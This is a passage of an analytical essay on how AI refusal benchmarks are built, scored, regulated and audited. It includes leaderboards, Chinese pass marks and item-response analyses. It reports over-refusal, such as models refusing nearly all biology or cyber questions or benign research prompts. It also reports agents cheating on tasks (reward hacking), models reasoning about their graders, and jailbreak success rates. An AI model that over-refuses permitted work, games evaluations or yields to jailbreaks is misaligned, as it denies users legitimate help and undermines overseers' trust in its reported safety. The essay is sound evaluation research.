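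These winners are weaker evidence against the broader claim that measurability shaped the field. Cybench was hard to build, with 27 authors, but it is easy to grade. In contests like those Cybench draws on, a competitor proves success by recovering a hidden string of text, which a program can check at once. None of the eight winners is an uplift study. Judges whose criteria include ease of evaluation have good reason to prefer hacking challenges to an experiment with human participants, even if both address misuse.

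Entrants may have been more interested in refusal than the judges were. The Center for AI Safety says robustness was the most popular of the competition's four categories. Jailbreak benchmarks would belong there, but so would tests like AgentDojo, and the Center doesn't say how many entries were refusal benchmarks. The judges may have passed over dozens of them or seen only a few. The organizers asked for more future work on agents, emerging capabilities and realistic settings, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, called the science of measuring capabilities underdeveloped, but neither asked for more lists of harmful requests.

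The SafeBench prize could not have motivated the early refusal benchmarks. AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench and StrongREJECT came out before the competition opened, which made them ineligible. JailbreakBench, OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench came out within three months after it opened, so their authors had probably started work without knowing about it. The prizes were also modest for the effort involved. With about a hundred entries, the average payout per entry was roughly $2,500, about what Souly and colleagues spent on human labels alone. Cybench won $50,000, or about $1,850 per author, though BioLP-bench won $20,000 with a single author.

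Researchers could also enter a paper they had already written, provided it came out after the competition opened. For them, the prize was a bonus on top of a publication. *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (Invariant Labs, 2025) notes that AgentDojo's developers had already presented it at NeurIPS 2024, four months before they won.

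## Leaderboards, developers' safety reports and rules that call for refusal scores

Leaderboards, developers' safety reports and regulations can keep a benchmark in use for years, while a conference or prize fund rewards it only once. Each new model needs new scores, and a fixed list of prompts makes them easy to produce. Most of this use began too late to explain the first refusal benchmarks, but it could have encouraged later ones. It also shows which kinds of test people were willing to adopt.

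### HELM Safety

In November 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues at Stanford released HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that applied five existing benchmarks to 24 language models. They argued that capability tests had become fairly standard but safety tests had not, since nobody ran the same ones on all the major models. Private testing didn't solve this problem. The UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them, and outsiders couldn't check the pre-release tests that groups such as METR ran for Anthropic and OpenAI.

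The team checked which results developers or benchmark authors had already published. Of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, 17 had a full result and another 9 had one only for an older version of the model. Thirteen of the 24 models, including GPT-4o, had no result on any of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Size | Purpose in HELM Safety | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions | Social discrimination | Multiple-choice accuracy and a bias score |
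| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 harmful prompts | Requests that almost anyone would call harmful | LLM judge |
| HarmBench | 321 harmful prompts | Jailbreaks | LLM judge |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 attacks | Attempts to draw out harmful behavior | LLM judge |
| XSTest | 450 safe or unsafe prompts | Edge cases and over-refusal | LLM judge |

Four of the five benchmarks test how a model responds to harmful requests, and language models grade all four. The XSTest paper labeled responses by hand, which is hard to keep up as a leaderboard adds models.

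Kaiyom and colleagues wanted each benchmark in HELM Safety to cover a different kind of risk, and they looked for candidates in the review by Röttger and colleagues and in their own survey. A new prompt set could get onto a leaderboard like this if it was public and easy to run. An uplift study couldn't, because its results come from people who worked with particular models at a particular time. But HELM Safety also gave researchers a reason not to write new prompt sets. It reused existing prompts, and if the field had agreed on its five benchmarks as the standard, there would have been less need for another.

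MLCommons made a similar case a month later when it released AILuminate, which gives widely used models safety grades. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), MLCommons president Peter Mattson compares AI with other complex technologies such as cars and complains that companies putting AI into products have "no standardized way of evaluating product safety". A fair comparison requires the same prompts and the same scorer for every model. Leaderboards would therefore have a good reason to use fixed tests even with unlimited budgets, so the popularity of these tests on leaderboards isn't by itself evidence that cost was the deciding factor.

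### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety ranking on December 1, 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the ranking as a measure of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The ranking combines five evaluations. Four of them (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) come from public evaluations. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks.

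Most of the index is therefore another reuse of older tests, some of which already measured both kinds of error. *FORTRESS* (2025) gives each model a risk score and an over-refusal score, and lower is better for both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.09, but a high over-refusal score of 21.80. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused fewer harmless requests but had a much higher risk score. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score, 78.05. To rank these models, one has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

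Artificial Analysis does this with what it calls a refusal-weighted mean. It takes the share of harmful requests that the model refused and the share of harmless requests that it answered, and gives the first more weight because the harms are so serious. If this is an ordinary arithmetic mean, the formula is:

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × answer rate

where w is more than one half. The table applies it to two invented models, one cautious and one obliging, and to a model that refuses everything. The 70/30 weights are illustrative, and the last column shows equal weights for comparison.

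| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with 70/30 weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98% | 80% | 92.6 | 89.0 |
| Obliging | 88% | 99% | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 70.0 | 50.0 |

The cautious model scores higher overall when refusals have 70% of the weight and harmless requests have 30%, but lower when the weights are equal. The order changes at about 66% for refusals. With 70/30 weights, a developer could raise its refusal rate by one point, lose two points on harmless requests and still get a higher overall score. Whether that is a good trade depends on who uses the model.

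The weighted mean keeps a model that refuses everything out of first place, but still gives it 70 points in this example, whereas Youden's J would give it zero.

The company is open about what it left out. With NVIDIA and Microsoft, and with support from about two dozen other organizations, it developed a wider list of 15 example risks in five areas. The first version of the index covers only four of these risks: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), manipulative design, bias and data protection are planned for later versions.

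The article gives two reasons for its choice of harms. First, the harms are nearly universally condemned, have no legitimate use and worried the industry partners most, which makes them a suitable baseline for the industry to build on. Second, the index deliberately omits areas where the right response is a matter of judgment or depends heavily on context. The first reason is about importance and the second is closer to ease of measurement, but both favor the same harms. If everyone agrees that a model should refuse, the harm is probably serious and the response is easy to mark right or wrong. The index is therefore poor evidence for either explanation on its own.

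The article opens by citing recent incidents in which models persistently and resourcefully pursued the goals people gave them, often with harmful side effects. The index doesn't measure this behavior because it tests refusals, and the people who set those goals may have asked for nothing harmful. Malicious use of tools, the nearest item under hacking, is also left for later. The index's makers fairly call it a first step, but a refusal test was what they could build from four existing evaluations.

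Vidgen and colleagues had already started from clear cases in 2023, when they built SimpleSafetyTests from prompts that models should refuse in the vast majority of applications. Such a baseline can identify a dangerous model but is little help in judging how a model handles harder cases. In the study by Weidener and colleagues, three of 19 models failed to refuse even 15 control prompts that any model should have declined. But the widest disagreement was over legitimate biology research prompts, which an index of harms with "no legitimate use" leaves out.

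Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate risk because it matches what a determined attacker could do in each case. But a gap in scores between the two groups then reflects the filters as well as the models' training.

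### Scoring cheating, costs and capability

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company was updating in early December 2026, covers much more than refusals. Gray Swan is one of the supporters of the list of risks behind the Artificial Analysis index, and the tracker's five areas of general risk are nearly the same as that list's. The tracker adds four areas of catastrophic risk: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It includes 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models.

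Two of the benchmarks measure how often jailbreaks get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Another gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat, which is called reward hacking. The table shows three models released in November 2026, and lower scores are better on every benchmark.

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
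|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs. It scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, which are manipulative design tricks. Gray Swan was thus already scoring several of the things that Artificial Analysis had put off, though they may have cost more to measure. Gray Swan has chemical and biological results for 54 models but cheating results for only 20, possibly because an agent has to work through a whole task, which takes more computing than answering a prompt. The cheating benchmark could also have fewer results because it is newer.

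A score that looks close to the limit can still leave a dangerous gap. At a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.986^100). Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It also runs public competitions to find new attacks and has paid participants more than $1 million in prizes. In the newest competition, held in November 2026, attacks succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. Private items and new attacks make it harder for developers to train for the test. But outsiders can't inspect the questions, a drawback Kaiyom and colleagues also saw in private testing. Gray Swan publishes its methods and results, which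 helps, but readers still can't check whether a prompt is badly written.

The research organization FAR.AI's leaderboard reports the cost of an attack instead of a refusal percentage. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This cost is closer to what a defender wants to know than the share of prompts a model refused. Estimating it also takes more work, which may be why FAR.AI began with four models when HELM Safety had 24.

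Other rankings include refusal as one part of a larger score. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index averages six tests of high-risk behavior, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. One uses virology questions that a model should refuse, another tests resistance to jailbreaks, and a third tests overconfidence. The press has begun to cover how models behave as autonomous agents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported large differences among leading models, with open models faring worst.

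Capability rankings can instead encourage developers to reduce refusals, because a model loses points when it refuses a harmless test question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, describes the trouble evaluators had with Claude Fable 5, which passed some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in its scores. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure, and reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35%. A developer that cared only about its rankings would therefore have a reason to measure over-refusal.

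### What developers report

Leading developers still publish refusal results with each major model, mostly from their own tests. On its safety evaluations page, OpenAI describes a standard set of prompts that test for disallowed content and over-refusal, and a harder "challenge" set meant to measure further progress. An automatic grader scores both. The second set suggests that the first was nearing saturation, since a developer has little reason to make a harder version of a test that still separates its models well.

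By September 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests drawn from real use and from people hired or invited to attack the model. It reported that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Some scenarios contained no explicitly harmful request, so the model had to recognize the danger from context. AdvBench has no such scenarios, and keyword grading would not work for them.

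Models have more room to improve on these newer sets. On a set of jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, OpenAI reports that the refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. It released both models in the same year.

Anthropic's results on single harmful requests are closer to the maximum, but they haven't always improved. *Section 8*, a summary of part of the report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a harmless-response rate of 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate therefore nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test, because Anthropic had also added a category on illegal and controlled substances and rearranged others.

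In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models did. The safety instructions on Anthropic's consumer site lowered this rate.

Anthropic has added longer tests alongside the single requests. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with changing threats, and found that the model raised concerns about a user's goal earlier than previous models had. A refusal rate can't record that kind of improvement because it doesn't measure when the model objected. The report on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, followed by one on agents, according to the contents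 list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A single refusal rate is also ambiguous for those two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Fable may therefore need to refuse a request that Mythos should answer. A public benchmark with one correct response per prompt cannot account for who is asking.

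Refusal tests seem to have become routine. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models for classifying content, yet it has sections on disallowed content and jailbreaks. Once a company has the prompts and the grader, testing another model costs very little. These reports also cover much more than refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how someone will grade them, and warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Similarly, a refusal rate of 99% on a benchmark doesn't establish that a model will refuse reliably elsewhere.

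Developers' habits only partly support the claim about rewards. Developers wanted refusal scores, but they increasingly wrote their own tests, and earlier model releases had used few of the open datasets. Academics who hoped a leading company would report their refusal benchmark would usually be disappointed, and a place on a public leaderboard was a more realistic goal.

### China's pass marks for refusal

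Unlike leaderboards, China's rules specify how many questions to ask and what score is sufficient. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the country's technical committee on cybersecurity standards, sets out how companies should assess the generative AI services they offer to the public. Companies submit the results when they register a service with the authorities.

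Each company builds two banks of questions. The first contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering 17 risks with at least 20 questions for each. Eight of these risks concern what the document calls socialist core values, such as inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. The other nine are forms of discrimination. The second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer. Its topics include China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

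The company then draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. A model that refused everything would fail the second test, so the rule avoids the worst fault of early refusal benchmarks. It also stops a company from satisfying the censors by having its model avoid every question about China. A model that passes both tests has a Youden's J of at least 0.90.

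To pass, a model can make at most 15 mistakes in each sample of 300 questions. A model that would refuse 93% of all such questions still has about a one in ten chance of passing, and one that would refuse exactly 95% passes only a little more than half the time. The company also writes the questions and may run the assessment itself, so it could choose questions that its model handles well. The signatures on the report must cover at least three managers' roles, which discourages cheating but doesn't make the questions harder.

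The 2024 document, as translated by Georgetown University's CSET, makes the pass rates binding but only recommends the minimum of 20 questions per category and monthly updates to the first bank. A company that does not meet a requirement has to explain why and describe how it plans to meet it.

The national standard that followed, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. Its main text requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal and unhealthy information, and to answer all others. The question banks and pass rates are unchanged but now appear in an appendix of reference methods. The appendix also calls for people, not software, to check the 600 or more responses. At a minute each, this would take about ten hours, so even a government that wants human grading can get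 refusal scores with little labor.

A separate requirement covers harmful content in the model's answers, so regulators don't rely on refusals alone. Companies build a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks, and at least 90% of sampled responses must contain none of those risks. Under the 2025 standard, people check one sample of 1,000 and software checks another. Like the refusal test, this test uses fixed questions and a pass rate.

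These rules created demand for prompt lists, since every provider needs at least 1,000 questions on refusal and has to keep its bank of harmful questions up to date. But the rules probably explain little of the growth in open benchmarks. They don't require companies to publish their questions, AdvBench and XSTest came out before the first draft in October 2023, and most of the datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed were only in English.

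The rules are more useful as an example of an institution that had its own priorities and didn't need publications. Political content comes first in the list of risks, so refusal was evidently important to the regulators as well as easy to count. In the 2024 document, TC260 also told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of AI in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. It set no question bank or pass rate for any of these dangers, and the main text of the 2025 standard doesn't mention self-copying AI or biological weapons.

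## Statistical audits of what refusal scores tell us

A pass mark is useful only if the score behind it reflects how safely a model behaves. Researchers can't check this directly, because nobody has an independent list of which models are safe. But they can compare many models' scores and look for signs of a problem, such as a test that every model passes or two refusal tests that rank the same models differently. Most of these audits date from 2026, so they can't show what the designers of earlier benchmarks knew. They are better evidence of how well the easy tests measure safety.

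### Three saturated datasets

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, published in October 2026, audited the four HELM Safety datasets that contain harmful requests, using the leaderboard's results for 81 models. Two LLM judges had graded every response on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a response as a pass only if both gave it the top mark. Even so, models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items in SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest.

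The researchers call these three datasets saturated because almost every model passes almost every item. Suppose one model passes 91 of SimpleSafetyTests' 100 prompts and another passes 95. The difference is clearest if the second model passes every prompt the first does, plus four more. Even then, if the two models were equally safe, all four disagreements would favor the same model one time in eight, so the scores are weak evidence that the second model is safer.

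Saturation also depends on which models are tested, because prompts that are too easy for one group of models can still separate another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a September 2026 study of 53 models, called a benchmark saturated if the gap between the best model and the median one was less than 5% of the possible range of scores. XSTest's harmful prompts were not saturated under that definition, perhaps because the study used a different rule and a different mix of models, some of them very small.

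### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

Models passed an average of 67% of HarmBench's items, which left enough variation to analyze further. The researchers tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains the scores. If it does, one number per model should be enough to predict which items the model passes.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives each model a tendency to refuse, θ. It also gives each item a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the item separates cautious models from permissive ones. The chance that a model passes an item is:

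P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a model with θ = 1 and items with a = 1, the chance is 73% on an easy item with b = 0 and 27% on a hard one with b = 2. More complex versions give each model several values of θ, such as one for direct requests and another for requests set in a longer scenario.

The researchers hid a fifth of the pass-or-fail results, fitted each version to the rest and used it to predict the hidden results. They repeated this for five random splits. The table gives the prediction error as log-loss, where lower is better. The last column converts this into the typical probability that each version gave to the actual result. For comparison, the first row shows a guess based only on the 67% average.

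| What the prediction uses | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate only | 0.63 | 53% |
| One tendency, simplest version | 0.330 | 72% |
| One tendency, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two tendencies, without labels | 0.287 | 75% |
| Three tendencies: direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven tendencies, by type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

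All five splits favored three tendencies over one, so the researchers have good reason to reject a single trait. But a single tendency, combined with differences between items, raises the typical probability from 53% to 72%, and splitting it in three adds only five more points. The audit also reports a log-loss of 0.470 for another one-tendency version, which makes the gap between one tendency and three look much larger. That version includes the simplest one as a special case, so it should fit the data at least as well, but it fitted worse, which suggests a technical problem with the fit.

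Much of the split comes from the copyright items. Of the 398 items, 100 ask a model to reproduce copyrighted text, and the researchers point out that success depends mostly on what the model memorized in training. Models' scores on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but copyright scores correlated at only 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual ones.

The researchers then removed the copyright items and repeated the test. Assuming two tendencies still gave better predictions than assuming one in all five splits, but the typical probability rose only from 74.6% to 75.7%. They say this doesn't establish two distinct traits. The HarmBench score on this leaderboard therefore mixes refusal with memorization, but there is only slight evidence that refusing dangerous requests involves more than one trait. Reporting the copyright results separately would fix most of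 the problem with almost no extra work.

### Items that favor one developer

The audit's second test was for differential item functioning, which occurs when models of equal overall ability but from different developers pass an item at different rates. Suppose that, among models with similar overall scores, five of six OpenAI models pass an item but only two of four Anthropic models do. The odds of passing are 5 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic, an odds ratio of 5. If passing depended only on a general tendency to refuse, the ratio should be close to 1.

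The researchers sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated ability and combined each item's odds ratios across the bands. With 398 items, some large ratios would appear by chance, so they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference. They flagged only items more extreme than the most extreme item in 95% of the simulations.

The researchers flagged 13 items, or about 3%. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one flag remained. This suggests most of the flags came from combining different kinds of request into one score. But they caution that the separate scores include the items being tested, which could hide real differences between developers. Models from one developer also share training methods, so the 32 models provide less evidence than 32 independent ones would.

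The same test flagged no items when it compared closed models with open ones, even though closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and open models passed 50.7%. This counts in HarmBench's favor, because the gap doesn't seem to come from a few peculiar items.

The audit covers only this leaderboard's version of HarmBench, graded by two LLM judges. The researchers didn't repeat it with HarmBench's original classifier, which might have produced a different pattern.

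### Agreement between refusal benchmarks

Tests of the same property should agree with each other, which is called convergent validity, and should agree less with tests of different properties, which is called discriminant validity. For example, two thermometers should agree more closely with each other than with a bathroom scale. Psychologists usually compare a new test with one they have already validated, but few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared whole groups of benchmarks.

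Researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured, and dropped eight with unreliable rankings. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of benchmarks' rankings of the models. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, usually ranked the models similarly. The ten refusal scores often didn't, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. A model's rank on one refusal benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank on another.

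The researchers don't take this as proof of bad design, since refusal may have several parts. Their refusal group includes plain requests, jailbreaks, translated prompts and multiple-choice questions, and a model could do well on some and badly on others. Whatever the cause, people reading a leaderboard can't assume that "refusal" means the same thing on different benchmarks.

The results for individual items are more favorable. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers checked whether giving each model two separate scores predicted its answers better than one shared score. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure. Separate scores improved AUC by only 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks, compared with 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal. The larger figure may partly reflect the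 method, since a single score can't represent two tests when models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The average correlation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks was −0.42, with both scored so that higher is better. A benchmark with only harmful prompts therefore partly ranks models by general caution. The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones. Developers may be getting better at avoiding the trade-off, although each half of the sample is small.

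The study also reports that using an LLM judge predicts agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a subject does, but its analysis can't properly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the subject. It covered only reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. No reasoning or comprehension benchmark used an LLM judge, and every refusal benchmark did except the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench. Experiments that swap scorers while keeping the responses fixed are much better evidence of whether scores reflect the grading method more than the models, which would be a serious problem.

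### Safety scores and general capability

An earlier audit, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), warned that a safety score might rise just because models were becoming more capable. Its title refers to presenting such gains as progress on safety. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose SafeBench competition also asked entrants to separate safety from capability.

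The team collected results for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on a common scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's value on this combination as its capabilities score and calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. For jailbreak tests, they used the share of attacks that failed, so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

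For comparison, they noted that the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities about as strongly is hard to distinguish from one more capability test. They counted correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
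| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, used as a measure of alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behavior in text adventure games | −49.9% |
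| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The negative figures mean that more capable models behaved worse. TruthfulQA's high correlation is awkward for developers because the benchmark was the most popular open safety dataset in the model releases that Röttger and colleagues examined in 2024.

A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is unrelated to safety, since a more capable model may be safer in some respects. Ren and colleagues argue more narrowly that safety research should add something beyond what ordinary progress already delivers. They also accept that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Random safety scores would have almost no correlation with capability.

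These results come from old models, but the 2026 study of 56 benchmarks found a similar problem with newer ones. Its ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks tended to correlate more strongly with capability tests than with other safety tests. The researchers describe refusal and over-refusal as exceptions. For example, OR-Bench's over-refusal score had an average correlation with other over-refusal tests at least 0.52 higher than with any group of capability tests they tried.

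The multiple-choice part of SG-Bench looked more doubtful than the other refusal tests because its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with scores on Law School Admission Test questions, though results for individual items suggested that the two tests measured different things. Refusal benchmarks seem to provide information that capability tests don't, and researchers can't say the same of several other kinds of safety benchmark. This counts against the idea that refusal tests spread only because they were convenient.

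### Refusal rates on biology prompts

A model's refusal rate doesn't always show how safe it is. In RefusalBench, the set of 141 protein-design requests from May 2026, Weidener and colleagues argue that ranking models by refusal rate puts them in the wrong order. They had a practical interest in the issue, since they work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had seen some providers' models refuse routine research tasks.

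The main measure is Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on the most dangerous tier of prompts minus the refusal rate on the benign tier. A second version replaces the dangerous tier with the 15 obviously harmful control prompts.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Dangerous tier refused | J with dangerous tier | J with control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
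| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.064 | 0.889 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, but it refuses benign requests almost as often as dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refuses more than Opus 4.5, but only in the benign and middle tiers, because Opus 4.5 already refused everything in the dangerous tier. A leaderboard based on refusal rates would show this change as an improvement.

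The claim that refusal rate misranks models applies mostly to the models that refuse most. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between refusal rate and the first version of J, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.78. It is fairly high because models that refuse almost nothing can't score well on either measure. Among the seven models that refuse most, the correlation is about −0.76, so the order is nearly reversed. This sample is small and rather uniform, since four of the seven are Anthropic models, but a safety-minded buyer would be choosing between these seven.

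A model's J score also depends on which tiers are compared, as the last two rows show. Nemotron is among the best models at refusing obviously harmful requests without refusing benign ones, but poor at separating the dangerous tier from the benign tier. GPT-5.4 Mini has the opposite pattern. Weidener and colleagues prefer the version of J that compares the dangerous and benign tiers because they consider it a harder and more relevant test. However, that version counts every answer to a dangerous-tier prompt as an error, even though those prompts describe legitimate research on dangerous organisms. The team assigned prompts to tiers using official lists and database labels, and they acknowledge that experts would have to judge which of the more ambiguous refusals were justified. Without those judgments, Nemotron's low score could mean that it answers prompts it should refuse or that it is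 reasonably helpful to scientists.

### Weighting refusals by how often people ask

A refusal benchmark also says little about how often a model will give harmful answers in practice, because some requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

One audit estimates how often a model fails to refuse a given kind of request in real use by multiplying its failure rate on a benchmark by prevalence, the share of real queries that are of that kind. Its example uses Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of the benchmark's self-harm prompts, and such requests made up 0.05% of WildChat queries. Multiplying the two gives 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries.

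Two of the four results in their table are wrong. The table below recalculates them from the paper's own inputs.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Frequency printed in the paper | Recalculated frequency | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 | 69 |
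| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 9,014 |

The printed figure for violence is about seven and a half times too high, and the one for sexual content is about seven and a half times too low. After correction, sexual content comes first and is almost six times as frequent as violence, whereas the paper puts violence far ahead. The correction doesn't affect the paper's main point, because the estimates still differ by a factor of about 800 while the refusal rates all lie between 81% and 98%.

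Most of that difference comes from prevalence. People asked for sexual content about 119 times as often as they asked about self-harm, while the model was only about seven times as likely to answer requests for sexual content. A benchmark that weights the four categories equally would report an average refusal rate of 89.6%. Weighting the categories by prevalence lowers the average to 84.6%, because sexual content then dominates it.

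The formula estimates how often the model fails to refuse, not how much harm it does. It assumes that real requests are as easy to recognize as the benchmark's prompts, and it counts every response that isn't a refusal, including harmless ones. It also leaves out severity. If an unrefused self-harm request does more than about 800 times as much damage as an unrefused request for sexual content, self-harm is the bigger problem despite being so rare. Requests for help with a biological weapon would be very rare but could still matter most. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend combining likelihood with severity, but severity is much harder to estimate than a refusal rate.

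### What a saturated test can still catch

A benchmark that no longer separates the leading models can still identify one with weak safeguards. The HELM Safety audit acknowledges that its three saturated datasets may work well for weaker models. In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues sent each of 15 control prompts to each model five times. Seven models refused all 75 attempts and an eighth refused 72, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, and finding it took only 75 responses per model and a simple list of refusal phrases.

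An easy test can also show when a new version of a model is less safe than the last one. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and its developer investigates whenever a new version fails at least six of 100 prompts. If the refusal rate hasn't changed, the developer would investigate needlessly less than 2% of the time. If the true rate fell to 90%, the test would catch the drop about 94% of the time. If it fell only to 96%, which doubles the number of failures, the test would catch it about one time in five. A saturated benchmark can therefore detect large drops in safety but often misses small ones, which can matter a great deal when millions of people use a model.

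Checking for regressions is a good reason to rerun old tests, but a weaker reason to write dozens of new ones, because a developer needs to use the same prompts each time. The best reason to replace a list of prompts is that models may have trained on it and could pass by recognizing the wording. One 2026 project, for example, trained a model on 250 AdvBench prompts.

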